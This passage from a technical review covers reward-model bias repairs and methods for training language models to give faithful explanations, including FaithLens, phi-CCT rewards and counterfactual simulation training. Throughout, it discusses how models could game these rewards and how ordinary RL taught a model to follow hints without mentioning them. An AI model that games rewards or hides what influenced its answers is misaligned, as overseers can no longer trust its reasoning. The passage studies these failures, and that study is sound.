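| 0 (bias removed) | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| −1 (length penalty) | −1.5 | +1.5 |

The weight on confidence is the same in every row. Removing the length bonus removed a restraint on confidence, because longer answers tend to contain more hedges.

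A length penalty also discourages any useful facts or working that a longer answer would contain. This could explain much of the lost accuracy on open questions, even if confidence played no role. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, and it used one small model and one reward model.

Sycophancy is another candidate for substitution. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person were 124.5 characters shorter on average, so a length penalty could favour them. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy did not change reliably. Nobody measured whether the shorter answers omitted more cues, but it is reasonable to suspect that they did, because Chua and Evans found that the shorter of two responses was usually the one without an admission.

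### Why a benchmark can miss the substitution

Developers usually test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. Their proof builds four cases with the same test answers and the same original and repaired reward models. The cases differ only in the model that training starts from, yet the outcomes range from success to harm. Even knowing the true quality of every test answer would not help. It does help to compare the answers that models produce when they optimise the original reward and the repaired one, while tracking features that the repair did not target.

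They also tested the regression method for length on five reward models. It reduced the average correlation between length and reward across a set of prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. However, among answers to the same prompt, all four leading reward models now favoured shorter ones, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before the correction. Training and best-of-N compare answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within each prompt is the one that affects what a model learns to write.

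Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published repairs and found that none had enough evidence to certify success. With five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting. One of these five was the method of Fein and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Lamparth's. Twelve others improved the optimised answers, but their evaluations tracked too few other features. The remaining 13 had no measure of true quality after optimisation.

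The later *BiasReducer* comes closer to the recommended test. It trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, once on the original scores of RM-Mistral-7B and once on the edited scores. Average length rose from 274 words to 331 with the original reward and 285 with the edited one. Sycophancy, as scored by a model judge, rose from 0.06 to 0.08 with the original reward and fell to 0.04 with the edited one. The judge's quality rating rose with both, slightly more with the edited reward. These measures do not show whether the trained model became more confident or less accurate.

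### Similarity to a reference explanation

Removing style bias can at best make a reward model give equal scores to a faithful explanation and an invented one with the same wording. To score the faithful one higher, the reward has to depend on something else, such as an expert's explanation of the same answer.

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to tutor students for Italian medical-school entrance exams. A small language model converts each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. If $v$ is the vector for the model's explanation, $v_{\text{tutor}}$ the vector for a human tutor's, and $v_{\text{avg}}$ an average over many explanations, the main reward is

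$$4\,\big[\cos(v, v_{\text{tutor}}) - \cos(v, v_{\text{avg}})\big].$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Subtracting the average is necessary because explanations of any question tend to resemble one another. An explanation with a similarity of 0.85 to the tutor's and 0.65 to the average would receive a reward of 0.8. The model also received rewards for giving the right answer, using the required tags, and writing any text in its reasoning section.

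Three model judges preferred the trained model's explanations to the starting model's. The trained model's lead of 88 Elo points corresponds to winning about 62% of comparisons. Rewards based on word overlap or a model judge gave almost the same accuracy on reasoning questions, but less popular explanations.

The abstract reports better "faithfulness", but the judges assessed soundness, clarity, completeness and focus. A model can earn the full similarity reward by learning how tutors explain such questions, regardless of what determined its own answer. For example, if a tutor had written about the atmosphere of Venus, a model that had copied "Venus" from the quiz page could earn the full reward by writing about the atmosphere too. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to training on human explanations applies here, although the reward is for similarity rather than exact imitation. The model is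 also rewarded directly for form, through the tags and the reasoning section. Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that a model could exploit the reward in unforeseen ways, but their experiments do not test whether it did.

### Helping a weaker model reach the right answer

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewards explanations for being useful. Its 8-billion-parameter model judges whether a document supports a claim and explains its verdict, so "faithfulness" in the paper's title means source support. During reinforcement learning, the explanation earns a point if an untuned Llama 3.1 8B reaches the correct verdict after reading the document, the claim and the explanation. The model also earns points for a correct verdict and the correct format.

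This has an advantage over asking raters which explanation they like, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict gets no reward if it misleads the weaker model. GPT-4.1 rated the explanations 90.4 out of 100 on average with this reward and 84.7 without it, and the verdicts were slightly more accurate with it. In 120 comparisons with GPT-4o, people found FaithLens's explanation more informative in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%. They found it less readable somewhat more often than more readable.

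A model could still earn the point without a useful explanation. If the explanation opens with "The document does not support this claim", the weaker model need only repeat that verdict. The model also earns the point when the weaker model would have been right without the explanation. Si and colleagues compared a model's confidence with and without the explanation when they chose examples for SFT, keeping explanations that increased its confidence in the correct verdict, but the reward does not include this comparison.

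The reward also does not depend on how the model reached its verdict. The model might have guessed from a familiar name in the claim and then written a good argument from the document. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* raises this objection to MARIO, an earlier method that rewarded explanations for leading an outside judge to the correct answer. Such a reward can discourage a model from disclosing its biases. Neither GPT-4.1's ratings nor the human comparison tests whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its verdict.

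### Rewarding mentions of what mattered

In the same paper, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues turn the test behind the phi-CCT into a reward. They insert random words into questions, as well as hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The model's explanation of its answer to the altered question receives a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that did not, and 0 otherwise.

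The table gives phi-CCT scores for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B before and after GRPO training, on new questions from the training tasks and on two tasks not used in training.

| Model and type of insertion | Training tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Llama, hints | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
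| Qwen, hints | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

The gains on the training tasks are large. The highest score on held-out tasks, 0.691, comes from one model with one type of insertion, and the skill of mentioning random words barely carried over. The paper's text also describes an encouraging transfer from random words to hints, with a score of 0.178 for Llama, but in the paper's table that score is for the opposite direction, from hints to random words. Training on random words raised Llama's score on hints only from 0.038 to 0.057.

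Cheah and colleagues checked whether the trained models were using either of two shortcuts. They found no significant increase in copying the question, which would make the inserted word appear in the explanation. The models did write shorter explanations, which could help them avoid mentioning anything by mistake, and this was especially true of explanations that did not mention the insertion. The researchers therefore warn that more precise explanations may leave out useful context.

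Other shortcuts remain untested. The hints always suggested a wrong answer, and the model could see its own answer when it wrote the explanation. It could therefore earn most of the reward by mentioning the teacher whenever its answer matched the hint, without any insight into what had caused that answer. This might also explain why mentions of hints carried over to new tasks for Qwen, while mentions of random words did not.

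An explanation can also mention a word without giving it as a reason for the answer. In one question, Remy is in a hurry and "cut to the chase" when giving directions, and the options include making sure the directions are accurate (A) and organising them (B). Llama chose B until the researchers inserted the word "tutorially" into that option, and then it chose A. After training, it explained that Remy would not worry about making the directions accurate or "tutorially" organised. This explanation contradicts its choice of A, but earned full reward because it includes the inserted word.

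The researchers labelled which insertions changed the answer only once, before training, and did not update the labels as the model changed. Some of the gain could therefore come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final test uses the trained model's decisions or the original model's.

### Training examples with the decisive word

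Doi and colleagues avoid reinforcement learning by fine-tuning on examples built from the word whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. Faithfulness still improved when the models could name any number of words. On short posts, the share of faithful explanations rose from 21.6% to 45.1% for the 7B model. For the 13B model, training on posts also raised faithfulness by 7.2 percentage points on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and by 4.4 points on news topics. This transfer to other tasks was reliable only when the model listed words, not when it had to blank them out or rewrite the text.

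A model could pass this test by following a simple rule, such as naming the most emotional word in a post. To check, Doi and colleagues counted the words in explanations that passed. These included "hate" and "love" for posts, and "Iraq" and "Google" for news headlines. They take the difference as a sign that the model was not following one fixed rule. But a rule of naming the word most typical of the topic would produce the same lists. A stronger check would test whether one model's explanations identify another model's decisive words equally well, as Mayne and colleagues did with explanations from different models.

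### Predicting the model's answer to a changed question

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, also use a second model as a reader, but it predicts the first model's answer rather than the correct one. The first model answers a question that contains a cue, writing out its reasoning, and then answers the same question without the cue. The reader is given the original question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the first model's answer to the version without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction matches that answer.

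In the Venus example, the model answers "Mercury" when the quiz page is removed. A reader who saw reasoning about the planet's atmosphere would wrongly predict "Venus". If the reasoning credited the quiz page, the reader would at least know that the answer might change.

When the reasoning fails, the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence, trying up to ten times until the reader predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely. Hase and Potts found this method five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. They also compare each prediction with one made from the answer without the reasoning, and give more weight to reasoning that helped or misled the reader. The reward in *FaithLens* doesn't include this comparison.

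For cues, the main measure combines the share of influenced answers that the reader catches, $T$, with the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears, $S$:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{T \cdot S}.$$

A reader that catches 30% of the answers influenced by a cue and clears 95% of the others scores 0.53. A reader that flags every answer scores 0, so a model gains nothing by claiming that every cue influenced it. Training raised the score by about 35 points, and the experiments included models of up to 235 billion parameters. When the changed questions were more general, such as asking for the least instead of the most, the reader's accuracy rose by only 2 points.

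The training did not carry over to cues that argue against an option, which suggests that the models learned something narrower than reporting what influences them. Perhaps they learned to add a statement whenever they follow a suggestion. By design, the method does not target the influence itself, so a trained model may still defer to a professor as long as its reasoning reveals that it did.

Without a reward of this kind, reinforcement learning can teach a model to use a shortcut without mentioning it. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), 75% of the hints in a set of arithmetic problems were correct, so a model could reach about 75% accuracy by following them. Ordinary training taught the model to follow the hints, but the model rarely mentioned them. Four changes to the training made it mention them much more often, and one of them also made it better at resisting wrong hints.

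Rewarding a poor measure of faithfulness can make explanations less faithful. *CRoS* (2026) examined rewards for reasoning that affects the answer. Rewarding earlier measures of this effect tended to shorten the reasoning, which left less room to acknowledge a hint's influence. Averaged over four kinds of hint, the untrained model's reasoning acknowledged that influence in 20.2% of cases. An answer-only reward lowered this to 18.8%, and the paper's new reward raised it to 34.0%. No other method in the comparison did better than the untrained model.

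### Extra samples and altered prompts

All the measured approaches require more computation than a text-only reward. Ferreira and colleagues' cue-aware reward needs one extra answer for each response. Doi and colleagues' method needs about 650,000 altered texts for 50,000 posts averaging 13 words. Building the examples took 21 to 30 hours of processor time on A100 chips, longer than the training. Cheah and colleagues generated 16 explanations for each prompt and trained each model for about 60 hours on a single consumer graphics card. Hase and Potts needed one response to each original question for cues but 16 for the more general changes, because rewriting failed more often for those changes.

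Good altered prompts are harder to get than computing time, because the alterations must change the answer often enough for the model to learn from them. If an inserted word matters in only 5% of cases, a model that never mentions it still earns 95% of the reward. Cheah and colleagues therefore kept sampling until half the insertions changed the answer, which also makes their scores higher than they would be in normal use. If explanations mention 80% of influential words and 20% of the rest, the phi-CCT is 0.60 when half the words are influential, but 0.31 when only 5% are.

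The altered prompt must also differ from the original in only one way and still read naturally. Cheah and colleagues had a language model rank candidates for naturalness, but the odd word "tutorially" still got through. Hase and Potts selected general changes for which the reader's own answer differed from the model's, since otherwise the reader could predict the model's answer without using its reasoning.

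Some influences on a model's answer are not in the prompt, so a developer cannot remove them to see whether the answer changes. This test works for the quiz page, but not for what the model learned about Venus in pretraining.
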